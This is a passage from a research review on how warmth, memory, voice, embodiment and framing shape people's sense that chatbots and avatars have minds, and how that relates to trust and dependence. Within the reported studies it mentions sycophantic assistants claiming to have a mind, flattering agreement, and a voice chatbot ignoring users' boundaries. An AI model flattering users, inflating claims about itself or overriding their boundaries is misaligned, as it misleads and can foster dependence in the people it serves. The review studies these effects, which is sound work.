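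After a single session, the corresponding difference in belief was only 0.9 points and not significant. The reported p-value implies that the true effect was probably below about 3 points, so the trial wasn't simply too small to detect the change. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to AI systems in general. However, the single-session group answered these questions about a month after their conversation, so their beliefs might have shifted on the day and then shifted back.

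Belief in AI consciousness rose roughly linearly with the dose, while liking and attachment peaked at 0.5. A company that tuned its chatbot to user ratings might therefore choose a dose that still raises belief, though less than a higher dose would. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a model at a dose of 0.28.

### Memory and simulated users

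Memory was the cue on which the six accounts of presence and social response made different predictions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the chatbot with memory received summaries of the user's earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember, participants gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, but it made AI assistants seem 4.5 points more conscious and the chatbot seem 3.0 points more like a friend.

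These small effects fit the idea that a shared history makes a character seem a bit more like a person. They don't show whether Slater's account is better than the others, because nobody asked participants whether the conversation seemed to be really happening.

People also credited chatbots with memory they didn't have. Among participants whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points higher for remembering than those with a distant one. Warmth evidently made the replies seem more personal. Friendliness made the chatbot seem to remember, but someone who asked only these participants might conclude the reverse, that memory makes a chatbot seem friendly. The same could happen with the interview avatar if a sympathetic tone makes its standard questions seem to depend on what the man has just said.

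Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, also varied memory and warmth, but in 23,400 simulated conversations with language models playing the users. Each simulated user had a description, such as being outgoing or anxious about relationships. The assistant was neutral, sycophantic or "prosocial", meaning it encouraged the user's independence. Half of the assistants also knew five facts about the user. A trained classifier labelled every message in which the user treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?"

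About 34% of the simulated users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant. Making the assistant sycophantic raised this share by only 1.0 point, and making it prosocial didn't change it. But sycophantic instructions increased how often the assistant described itself as having a mind by 15.2 points. Memory raised the users' attributions by 3.2 points, partly because some users asked how the assistant knew things they hadn't told it. Without those questions, the increase was 1.8 points.

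A simulated user's messages show how a language model portrays a person, so these results don't establish that people are indifferent to how warm or flattering an assistant is. The portrayal also depends heavily on the model. A description of attachment anxiety raised mind attribution by 24 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and by less than 2 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. The effect of memory ranged from zero to 9.2 points. If two groups of real people differed this much, researchers would look for the cause before averaging their results.

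Yan and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real users than to simulated ones. That difference would produce the null result for style, and it fits the large effects of warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The studies differ in other ways too. The simulated conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, and the classifier labelled what users wrote, not how the assistant seemed to them, so it could count "What do you think?" even when it was just a turn of phrase. Simulations like these are a cheap way to choose which cues to test on people, and Yan and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for human studies.

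### The same model under a different description

The same-model criterion applies fully when only the description of a product changes. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two such experiments. In the first, 470 American adults watched either one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

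People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings for emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62 in the other groups) and cognitive ones (5.00, compared with 4.47). Ratings for bodily capacities stayed close to 1 in every group. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating what it had told them. They may still have wanted to go along with the video more generally. Even after watching it, people on average still mostly rejected the idea that language models have emotions.

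People trusted the output of language models most after the tool video (4.77) and least after the companion video (4.31), even though the companion video had made them attribute more of a mind to the models.

People who watched the machine video didn't attribute less mind than people who watched nothing. This somewhat supports Koplin and Moss's suspicion that telling users a chatbot isn't conscious would do little. But ratings of emotional capacities were already so low that they had little room to fall.

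Nine months later, the researchers repeated the video experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one answer, for example, Theta first said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there was completely banned.

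The companion video again raised mind attribution, but overall reliance hardly varied. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had watched. Contradictions had a much larger effect. Agreement was 85% when Theta's answer was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Each question had only two possible answers, so someone who ignored Theta and guessed would agree half the time.

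Contradictions reduced agreement most among people who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. If this holds up, explaining how a language model works could make people use it more carefully without changing what they think about its mind. However, this is one interaction in one experiment, and participants had no incentive to answer correctly beyond wanting to do the task well.

In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum to talk for 15 minutes to Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Before the conversation, some read that Jackie "thinks" and has a deep mind and emotions. Others read that Jackie "computes" and has no mind or emotion behind its social functions. The first description somewhat raised ratings of the kind of companionship that involves feeling present and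 in step with someone, but not ratings of whether Jackie could inspire or improve participants.

This result is closer to social presence than those of the video experiments, because participants had a conversation before giving their ratings. The result is modest, and most people remained sceptical about Jackie as a companion. The two descriptions also differed in more than whether they implied a mind. The first described a warm personality and the second a simulation of social functions, so readers of the first may have expected a nicer conversation.

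### More humanlike, but not more trusted

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, all of whom knew they were talking to a language model. They varied two sets of cues, design and sociability. With humanlike design cues, the model had a human icon and a name (Alex or a local equivalent), wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The other design had a robot icon and gave fast, uniform answers. With humanlike sociability cues, the model was warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions.

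On a five-point scale, the design cues alone raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was by 0.20 points, the social cues alone by 0.18, and both together by 0.39. The effects added up, with no sign that either set of cues depended on the other. But even both together did not raise ratings of how conscious, intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed. People who find a chatbot more humanlike evidently don't always find it more conscious, so a researcher who measured only one of these could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

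To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, which were worth money. The participant could send any number of them, x, to the chatbot. The researchers tripled what the participant sent, and the chatbot decided how many points, y, to return. The participant ended up with

(100 − x) + y

so it paid to send points only to a chatbot that would return more than it had received from the participant. People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one. A statistical test for equivalence ruled out anything but a small difference (more than 0.2 standard deviations), so this is good evidence that trust of this kind didn't change. The humanlike chatbot did get people to send more messages, though it also wrote more itself, which may have encouraged them.

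The game doesn't measure whether people follow a chatbot's advice. Participants learned that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, and someone who saw it as more human might reasonably have expected it to be either more generous or more selfish. The conversations were about harmless everyday topics, whereas the man preparing for his interview has more to lose from bad advice. But the game isn't the only evidence, because people's stated trust didn't rise across the whole sample either.

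The effects varied by country. In Brazil, the humanlike versions raised stated trust and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but little warmth lowered both. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, but they are still a reason not to assume that an American result applies to users everywhere.

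People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots whose personalities differed only in their wording. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and competent than the optimistic ones, but tended to donate more after talking to them. The pessimistic chatbots also left people in a worse mood, and gloomy talk about a cause might make giving seem more urgent whoever it comes from. A regulator who looked only at trust ratings would have judged the pessimistic chatbots less persuasive.

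### Coherence or company?

Most of the cues in these experiments seem to belong under company (having somebody to be with), and fewer under coherence (matching what the user expects). The sorting below is an interpretation, because the researchers didn't design their cues around these two categories.

| Cue | Looks like | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of its own feelings and thoughts | Company | Passages seemed more conscious (Kang and colleagues) |
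| Warmth, jokes and claims of experience | Company | AI seemed more conscious but no more helpful (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Name, human icon and informal style | Company | The chatbot seemed more humanlike, and trust stayed the same (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) |
| Contradictions within an answer | Low coherence | People agreed with the answer less often (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*) |
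| Memory of earlier conversations | Both | AI seemed slightly more conscious and no more likeable (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Description as having a mind | Neither | Jackie seemed slightly better company (Banks and Li) |

A description of the AI belongs in neither category because it changes what the user expects before the interaction begins. It can then change how coherent a reply is. For example, "Hearing that makes me sad" fits an AI described as a companion with a deep mind but is odd from one described as a text generator.

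In the table, the company cues changed how much of a mind people saw but had little effect on trust, while a coherence cue changed how much people agreed with an answer. If this pattern holds, designers would need different remedies for over-attribution and over-trust. But the pattern depends on comparing experiments that used different cues, measures and people. Contradictions are also a good reason to doubt an answer, so the drop in agreement may have nothing to do with an illusion.

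A proper test of the pattern would have to vary both kinds of cue and measure both illusions, and none of these experiments did. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) came closest. Its 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone, and either moved towards their opinion or kept to a balanced view. Compliments are a company cue, and sticking to a position is at least partly a matter of coherence.

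Compliments raised social presence, and people who felt more of it trusted the chatbot more. When a neutral chatbot came round to the user's opinion, people found it more authentic and trusted it more, but when a complimentary chatbot did so, the effect was reversed. Perhaps people don't notice one friendly signal but see two together as a sales technique. This might also explain why the highest level of warmth put people off in Kirk and colleagues' trial, since the vector increased both friendliness and agreement.

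A flattering chatbot can therefore make people feel more strongly that somebody is there while making them doubt that it means what it says. Since the two measures can move in opposite directions, they can't both be recording a general good impression. But doubting the chatbot's sincerity is different from losing the plausibility illusion, which is the sense that the depicted event is really happening. The man could decide that the interviewer's praise is insincere and still feel that he is in an interview, as he might with a human recruiter.

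## Voice, face and body experiments

A conversation with an avatar can feel more natural even while the avatar feels less like a person. Kroczek, May and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions*, found this pattern among 46 people, mostly women in their early twenties. Each participant wore a headset and sat at a virtual table across from a male avatar called Moritz. A language model wrote Moritz's lines, a synthetic voice spoke them, and his eyes stayed on the participant throughout.

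Participants spent eight minutes on each of three tasks. They began with small talk, asking Moritz questions from a virtual screen, such as whether he had brothers or sisters. Then they took a knowledge test, with questions such as what the world's highest building is, and could press a button to ask Moritz for help. Finally, they asked him to choose between two things, such as cats and dogs, and tried to persuade him to pick the other. The model had instructions to be extraverted with half of the participants and introverted with the other half. Moritz's face and voice were the same for everyone.

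After each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how natural the interaction had felt, which Kroczek and colleagues call realism. Participants also answered five questions about social presence.

| Task | Realism, extraverted Moritz | Realism, introverted Moritz | Social presence | Exchanges with Moritz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 27 | 22 | Highest | About 28 |
| Knowledge test | 35 | 33 | Lowest | About 14 |
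| Persuasion | 38 | 21 | In between | About 25 |

(The last column is a rough estimate, which multiplies the average number of questions by the average number of exchanges per question.)

Participants rated the knowledge test as more realistic than small talk (t(45) = 3.38, p = 0.004), but felt more social presence during small talk (t(45) = 3.72, p = 0.002). Both differences are about half a standard deviation. The same people gave both sets of ratings, so they weren't just reporting how much they enjoyed each task. This is good evidence that the two ratings measure different things.

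It is weaker evidence about the plausibility illusion, because "natural" doesn't mean the same as "really happening". People often ask computers for facts, so asking Moritz about a tall building may have felt normal, but it is odd to ask software questions from a list about its brothers and sisters. Participants also really were answering questions in the knowledge test, whereas they could only get to know Moritz in a fiction.

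Small talk always came first, so the order of the tasks could also have affected the scores. People might lose their sense of being with somebody as the novelty wears off, and find the headset more natural as they get used to it. But a steady change of either kind would have given the persuasion task, which came last, the highest or lowest score on that measure. It scored in the middle on both measures, although its differences from the other two tasks weren't significant.

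The amount of contact fits the social presence results better. Moritz was silent during the knowledge test unless someone pressed the button, and people had about half as many exchanges with him as in the other tasks. They may have felt less social presence because they spent little of the test talking to him. If so, the tasks changed both the event and the amount of contact, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A stronger test would keep one task, such as a job interview, and vary its features.

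The personality instructions come closer to that. They made no detectable difference to social presence, but in the persuasion task participants found the extraverted Moritz 18 points more realistic than the introverted one (p = 0.002). The extravert could use three sentences per reply and the introvert only two, which may explain why arguing with the introvert felt so unnatural. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on social presence.

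Participants also liked the extravert more, by 17 points, but they didn't ask him for help more often. With either version, they asked for help on 90% of the hard questions and 23% of the easy ones, so there was plenty of room for an increase, at least on the easy ones. People seem to have decided when to ask mainly by how much they needed the answer.

### The same model with and without a body

Comparing an embodied chatbot with a text chatbot that runs on the same model tests more directly what a body adds. In *To Embody or Not*, Wang, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 20 students in Singapore imagine surviving a plane crash and decide which items to salvage. The students worked through one crash with a text chatbot and another with a realistic on-screen avatar of a middle-aged man, which answered aloud. Both chatbots used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and had instructions to be confident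 and hard to persuade.

The students rated the text chatbot as more competent (4.26 against 3.54 out of 7, p = 0.01). Seventeen said it had been useful for the task, compared with eight for the man on the screen. They also tended to rate the text chatbot as more sociable (5.18 against 4.82), although this difference narrowly missed significance. These ratings suggest that a face and a voice don't always make a chatbot seem more sociable.

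Six students complained that the embodied partner gave in too easily, but only two said this of the text chatbot. Wang and colleagues suggest that flattery and easy agreement damage credibility more when the partner has a body. That could well be true, because people expect more from a man who looks sure of himself than from a text box, so he is less coherent when he gives up his opinion at the first objection. The man preparing for his job interview might forgive a text chatbot for praising every answer, but find the same praise odd from an avatar with a stern face.

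However, the embodied partner always discussed a desert and the text chatbot always discussed a frozen forest, so the students may have been reacting to the topic. For example, Llama could have had better ideas about the cold. Giving each partner the desert half of the time would have removed this problem. A less serious problem is that Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of rating, and the result for competence would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06).

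Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, used sound alone to give a voice assistant a body. The 24 participants sat on a swivel chair in a real room, wore headphones that let in outside sound, and had four three-minute chats with a model from Google. In some chats, the voice seemed to come from a particular place in the room and to move around. In some, participants also heard footsteps, typing, stapling or pouring water, as if the assistant were doing things while it talked.

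Both additions raised copresence. Four people said the moving voice had made them turn to look at it. But the sounds of activity lowered participants' ratings of how much they and the assistant attended to each other and how well they understood each other. (One sentence in the article reports a rise in understanding, but the rest of the article is consistent with a fall.) Participants also liked the assistant less when it made these sounds. Moving the voice did not have these negative effects.

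These manipulations therefore seem to affect copresence much more than the feeling of engaging with another mind. When Pimentel and Vinkers had a virtual woman turn towards a falling broom, copresence also rose and connectedness hardly changed. The sounds even moved two parts of the same questionnaire in opposite directions. If the lower scores for attention and understanding count as a fall in social presence, then under Skarbez, Brooks and Whitton's model, plausibility must have fallen enough to outweigh the gain in copresence. Footsteps with nobody walking could have lowered plausibility that much, but Cheng and colleagues didn't ask whether the conversation seemed to be really happening.

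The sounds may have made the conversation harder to follow. They may also have made the assistant seem present but inattentive, like someone who staples papers while you talk. If so, a low attention score might mean that the assistant seemed like a rude person rather than a machine. Asking separately whether the assistant could listen and whether it was listening would help to distinguish these two impressions.

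The same-model criterion fits this experiment well because the footsteps were recordings, independent of the language model. But Cheng and colleagues measured social presence, not mind attribution, so we don't know whether people attributed more feelings to the walking assistant than to the silent one.

Researchers can also change the display while keeping the character the same. In augmented reality, a virtual human appears in the user's actual room, and in virtual reality the room is virtual too. Quiros Ramirez, Wichert and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Interacting with LLM-powered virtual humans in AR and VR*, using a virtual human that ran on a language model. They report that the display affected social presence, and that participants liked the virtual human more in augmented reality but stood further away from it. A researcher who used closeness as a measure of warmth would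 have drawn the wrong conclusion about which version people preferred. Participants may have stood further away because the figure seemed more like a stranger whose personal space they should respect, or because they were being careful around real furniture. The display most plausibly affects the place illusion and copresence, and affects social presence only through them.

Letting users speak aloud may affect social presence less than one would expect. *Exploring Presence in Interactions with LLM-Driven NPCs* describes a virtual reality murder mystery in which players questioned suspects run by a language model. Players who spoke felt more immersed than players who used dialogue boxes, but social presence was similar in the two versions. Speaking seems to have drawn players into the investigation without making them see the suspects as more like people.

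### What an avatar does while it waits

Language models often take a second or two to reply. A pause that long before the interview avatar says "I'm sorry, that must have been hard" could make the avatar seem thoughtful or broken. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) compared four ways of filling a wait of about two seconds. In a virtual café, 18 participants talked to Alex, who played a childhood friend visiting from university. During the wait, Alex stood idle, said something like "hmm", tapped his fingers or looked around with folded arms, or had a loading symbol above his head.

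| During the wait | Lifelike (1 to 5) | Humanlike (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking gesture | 4.22 | 3.83 |
| Nothing | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| "Hmm" or similar | 3.44 | 3.39 |
| Loading symbol | 3.39 | 3.00 |

Gestures made Alex seem more lifelike than the loading symbol or the spoken fillers did, and more humanlike than the loading symbol did. These differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Arora and colleagues conclude that the loading symbol made Alex seem less human, but Alex scored only a third of a point lower with the symbol than when doing nothing. The evidence that gestures help is stronger, though their advantage over doing nothing narrowly missed significance even before correction (p = 0.056 for lifelikeness).

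The loading symbol probably weakens the plausibility illusion, because a symbol over someone's head doesn't fit a scene of meeting an old friend in a café. It also reminds users that they are talking to software. A thinking gesture fits the scene and suggests a mind at work, so it probably supports both the plausibility and social presence illusions. One participant responded socially to a delay caused by a remote server, saying that when Alex looked as if he was thinking, "it felt polite to wait".

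The spoken fillers were a somewhat unfair test of speech because the program picked them at random from 24 recordings. A cheerful "let me see" could follow bad news, which would be worse than silence. The wait was also about two seconds in every condition, so the experiment can't show how a longer or shorter pause would affect people. The ratings of how lifelike Alex was don't measure social presence, though the two are probably related. For the interview avatar, the useful comparison would be the same pause with and without a downward glance.

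### When a person takes over from a program

People also interpret a pause differently depending on who they think is pausing. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues had 24 people in headsets interview four virtual women, asking each the same five questions. Before each interview, an experimenter truthfully told the participant whether a person or a computer program was in control. In two of the interviews, control secretly switched from one to the other after the second answer. Afterwards, participants rated how much the woman had seemed to be under human control, how much copresence they had felt, and how much they liked her.

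| Told at the start | Who was really in control | Seemed human-controlled | Copresence and liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program throughout | Least | Lowest |
| Program | Program, then a person | Third | Second |
| Person | A person, then program | Second | Third |
| Person | A person throughout | Most | Highest |

People's beliefs about who was in control depended on what they had heard and seen at the start. They didn't detectably change their minds after a switch, even when they watched recordings of the interviews knowing that control might have changed. Copresence and liking depended on what the woman did. For example, among the interviews that began with a person in control, participants felt more copresence (p = 0.013) and liked the woman more (p = 0.017) when the person stayed in control. The two middle rows of the table are in opposite orders for belief and for feeling,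 but only the difference in belief is significant.

The "program" replayed recordings of the same experimenter who controlled the women live, so both versions had a real human voice and gestures. Live control could add only small things, such as answering at the right moment or reacting when the participant moved, yet even these made a difference. Such responsiveness is one of Slater's conditions for plausibility, and it also suggests that somebody is paying attention, so the manipulation probably affects both plausibility and social presence.

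The stable beliefs are less surprising, because participants had no reason to suspect a switch during the interviews and the recordings gave them little evidence of one. A stiff animation with a synthetic voice might well have changed their minds. But if they were just slow to notice, their feelings could still respond to something they hadn't noticed. The results fit the threshold model, in which belief and behaviour both matter, better than the view that belief makes no difference.

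Participants' explanations show that beliefs can change how people interpret a cue. Thirteen people took an unexplained delay as a sign of a computer processing the question, while 19 took visible thinking, such as a glance to the side, as a sign of a human. One participant said believing a person was in control may have made the delays look like thinking. Some participants read smooth movement as human, but one found it "too smooth". A two-second silence could make the man at his laptop nervous if he thinks a recruiter may be listening, but if he knows he is talking to software, he may just check his internet connection.

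The illusion of being with somebody may lead people to believe that an avatar has a mind, but the belief can also come first and make the same behaviour seem more like a person's. To find out which came first, researchers would need to ask about beliefs before the conversation as well as afterwards.

### A month of speaking or typing

None of these experiments lasted much more than an hour, so they can't show how people respond to a voice they hear every day. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. A third of the conditions used text, a third used a neutral voice, and a third used an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Each day, participants also received a personal topic, an impersonal topic, or no set topic.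 The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means compulsive or excessive use that does harm.

In their March 2025 analysis, Fang and colleagues found that, among people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time, users of either voice ended the month slightly less lonely, less dependent and with less problematic use than users of text. For dependence, the regression coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. These advantages shrank among people who used the chatbot for longer. With heavy use, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less time with other people than text was.

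The adjustment for time makes it doubtful that a voice protects people from dependence. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and people who used it for longer were more dependent. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking and more talking makes them dependent, comparing only people with equal amounts of use would leave this harm out of the result. Some of the extra time may be harmless, because hearing an answer takes longer than reading it. Dependent people may also choose to talk more, in which case their dependence would cause the longer use.

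The conditions also differed in what the chatbot said, because Fang and colleagues gave each voice its own instructions. A language model classified 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. It also classified 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of the text chatbot's, perhaps because it is easy to cut someone off in a spoken conversation. Someone who became less attached to the neutral voice may have been responding to its less empathetic wording.

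People who typed revealed more about themselves than people who used voice, and their conversations had more emotional content, even though a voice is mainly a company cue and might be expected to make conversations more personal. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, and that readers can imagine whatever voice suits them. The second idea fits Harms and Biocca's finding that students who typed to each other felt they understood each other's emotions better than students on video did. If it is right, an experimenter who adds a voice may be replacing the somebody a reader had imagined with a less suitable one.

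The trial didn't measure either illusion. At the end, people who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it, and people who trusted it more were more dependent too. These are correlations, and becoming dependent on a chatbot could also lead someone to think well of it. Unlike the four-week trial with steering vectors, this one didn't measure whether the conditions changed beliefs about AI consciousness. To isolate the effect of voice, researchers could give everyone the same written replies and have the computer read them aloud to half the participants.

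### Realistic faces and trust

In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag expected cartoonish avatars to be more trustworthy because, as designers often assume, an almost human face will put people off. They showed 491 people in Germany a one-minute video of an avatar explaining research on treating colour blindness with gene therapy. The avatar was male or female, and either fairly realistic or stylised, but the script was always the same.

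Viewers trusted the realistic avatars more, rating them higher for expertise, integrity and goodwill, though realism accounted for only about 1% to 4% of the variation in these ratings. They also rated the male avatars higher for expertise than the female ones. The stylised woman scored lowest, at 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.91 for the stylised man. This gap suggests that people apply their stereotypes about human faces to artificial ones.

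Even the "realistic" avatars scored only 2.90 on a five-point scale from artificial to real, so they may not have been human enough to be uncanny. Baake and colleagues made only one video for each combination, and viewers may have preferred a particular face or smoother lip movements. Some viewers may also have mistaken the realistic avatar for a human presenter, since the videos carried no AI label. If so, their trust would reflect that mistake and not the social presence illusion.

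Rating an avatar as trustworthy is also different from following its advice. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026) observed what people did when two avatars disagreed. The 21 participants had three minutes to switch off a device that beeped, flashed and vibrated. Through a see-through headset, they saw two versions of the same actor, one from a three-dimensional video recording and the other a computer-generated character with matching expressions. At three points the avatars gave conflicting instructions, such as one saying to remove the red cable and the other the yellow one.

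Trust and copresence ratings were about the same for both avatars. The researchers could analyse behaviour for 19 people, and it showed no clear preference either. Most people switched between the avatars or tried to obey both. Across the 57 conflicting instructions, they did what they heard first 65% of the time. With a loud countdown running, speaking order seems to have mattered more than how real the avatars looked.

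The small sample could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so the result doesn't show that realism has no effect on obedience. Both avatars were quite realistic, whereas Baake and colleagues compared a realistic face with a cartoon. Either set of instructions would switch off the device, so following an avatar was never a mistake. An experiment on over-trust needs one adviser to be wrong, as the interview avatar is when it tells the man to name a salary first.

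### Can a face be too human?

According to Arora and colleagues, Nowak and Biocca (2003) found that people felt more social presence when their partner had an image than when there was none. But a less humanlike image produced more copresence and social presence than a very humanlike one. The proposed explanation is that a realistic face raises expectations that the partner's behaviour fails to meet.

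Later experiments don't support this as a general rule. The German viewers trusted the more realistic avatars, and the two versions of the actor in the cable task produced nearly identical copresence scores (5.3 and 5.4 out of 7). But trust isn't social presence, and both studies used recorded performances, which couldn't respond to viewers and so had fewer chances to disappoint them. The cable task also had no avatar that was clearly unlike a human.

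The evidence supports the explanation slightly better than the finding. In Wang and colleagues' study, students were harder on a humanlike partner that gave in too easily, as one would expect if a face raises standards, but the result is uncertain because the crash scenarios differed. Zhang and colleagues found that people liked a virtual woman more when small details of her behaviour were live, with the style of her face unchanged. Both results suggest that it matters how well an avatar's behaviour lives up to its appearance.

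Testing Nowak and Biocca's explanation would require at least four versions of the interview avatar, combining a cartoon or realistic face with good or poor replies. If the explanation is right, poor replies should reduce social presence more for the realistic face than for the cartoon. With good replies, the realistic face should produce at least as much social presence as the cartoon.

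## Surveys and case reports from everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people choose which AI systems they talk to, how often and about what, and some keep talking to them for years. Surveys can estimate how many of these people believe the systems have an inner life, though the estimate depends heavily on the question asked. News reports can show what happens when someone acts on such a belief or defends it in public.

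### From 67% to 23%

The best-known figure comes from a July 2023 survey of 300 American adults by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, published in 2024. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. A third chose 1, meaning it clearly had none, and the other 67% gave it at least some possibility of consciousness. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) announced the result with a headline that included "Most people say yes".

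The headline is too strong, because the 67% includes anyone who chose 2 out of 100. Colombatto told McKenzie (2024), in *Tool or conscious entity?*, that the group ranges from people who attribute a little consciousness to people who attribute a great deal. When Colombatto and colleagues asked the same question in the summer of 2024, 57% chose a number above 1, but the median rating was 6. Someone who chooses 4 may simply be reluctant to rule out consciousness.

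In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for a probability instead of a rating. In May 2024, the median American adult gave a 5% chance that AI systems already had subjective experience. This is close to the median rating of 6 in the other survey, although that result could be reported as "Most people think ChatGPT may be conscious" and this one as "Most people think AI is almost certainly not conscious". AI researchers gave a median of 1%. The averages were higher, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority in each group gave high probabilities.

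An even smaller share of people say that AI consciousness is possible in principle. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Lucius Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people who have never thought about AI consciousness consider it possible. Yet anyone who believes ChatGPT might be conscious now must, to be consistent, also believe that AI consciousness is possible. The surveys had different participants, but the question format probably also contributed to the gap. People can easily attribute a small amount of consciousness on a slider, while they have to commit to an answer on a yes-or-no question about principle.

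The 2025 review *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* concludes that most people do not think current AI is sentient in any morally meaningful way. It cites a 2007 study in which people rated a social robot about as capable of feeling fear and pain as a dead person. The low medians are stronger evidence for the review's conclusion than the 67% is for the opposite conclusion.

It is hard to tell whether people are attributing more mind to AI over time. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports that Americans did so more in 2023 than in 2021. But the share who saw some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious fell from 67% to 57% over the following year. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed, because they know of no reason why growing familiarity with ChatGPT would lower the ratings.

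Questions about what people have felt are easier to answer, but they don't measure belief. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* draws on dialogues with people in more than 70 countries. It reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". These are two different experiences. The man practising for his interview could say yes because the avatar responded aptly to the news of his dismissal, even if it never seemed conscious to him. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes what appears to be the same result as one in three people believing that their AI might be conscious, although they had reported only an impression, possibly just of being understood.

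When the project asked which behaviours people would find convincing, 58.3% said adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, and 36.5% said statements of empathy. The lower figure for empathy fits the experiment with Claude's passages, in which empathy made little difference. However, the project found that what users say they want doesn't reliably predict when they attribute consciousness, so they may be poor judges of what would convince them.

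### People who use AI for company

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. In May 2026, 43% agreed that AI "understands me as a person", 36% that it "cares about my well-being", and 60% that it has the capacity to think and reason.

These figures describe only the 27% of adult internet users who qualified for the survey, not the general public. Using a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify, and Shimabukuro (2026) points out that this could include asking for a limerick about one's cat. Shimabukuro contrasts the 27% with a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, in which 4% of Americans said they used chatbots for companionship. The surveys' figures for companionship are similar, since only 20% of the people who qualified had turned to AI for companionship when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet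 users.

"Cares about my well-being" is also ambiguous. Some people will take it to mean that the chatbot has feelings for them, and others that it asks how they are and suggests seeing a doctor. Elon University's report on the same survey (2026) quotes a respondent who writes that AI doesn't care about them, though "it is good at making me feel like it does". This is close to a definition of the social presence illusion, and a user with this experience could honestly answer the survey question either way.

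*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports that other companion users also formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Teenagers may see their companions differently. McStay and Bakir (2026), in *Do AI Companions Understand?*, surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions, and most said that the companions understand. But "understand" may mean only that the companions reply sensibly, as when people say that a satnav understands postcodes.

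### Do frequent users see more of a mind?

In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Rainie and Husser's figures show a similar pattern among people who use AI socially.

| Respondents who | Low use | Moderate use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI understands them as a person | 14% | 36% | 61% |
| Agree that AI cares about their well-being | 12% | 29% | 53% |
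| Agree that AI can think and reason | 33% | 54% | 76% |
| Trust AI's information and advice completely or quite a lot | 11% | 38% | 66% |

The differences are large, although the low-use group probably contained only about 80 people. They could arise because talking to a chatbot makes it seem more like somebody, or because people who already think a chatbot cares about them have more reason to talk to it. People who find it cold may also give up and leave the high-use group.

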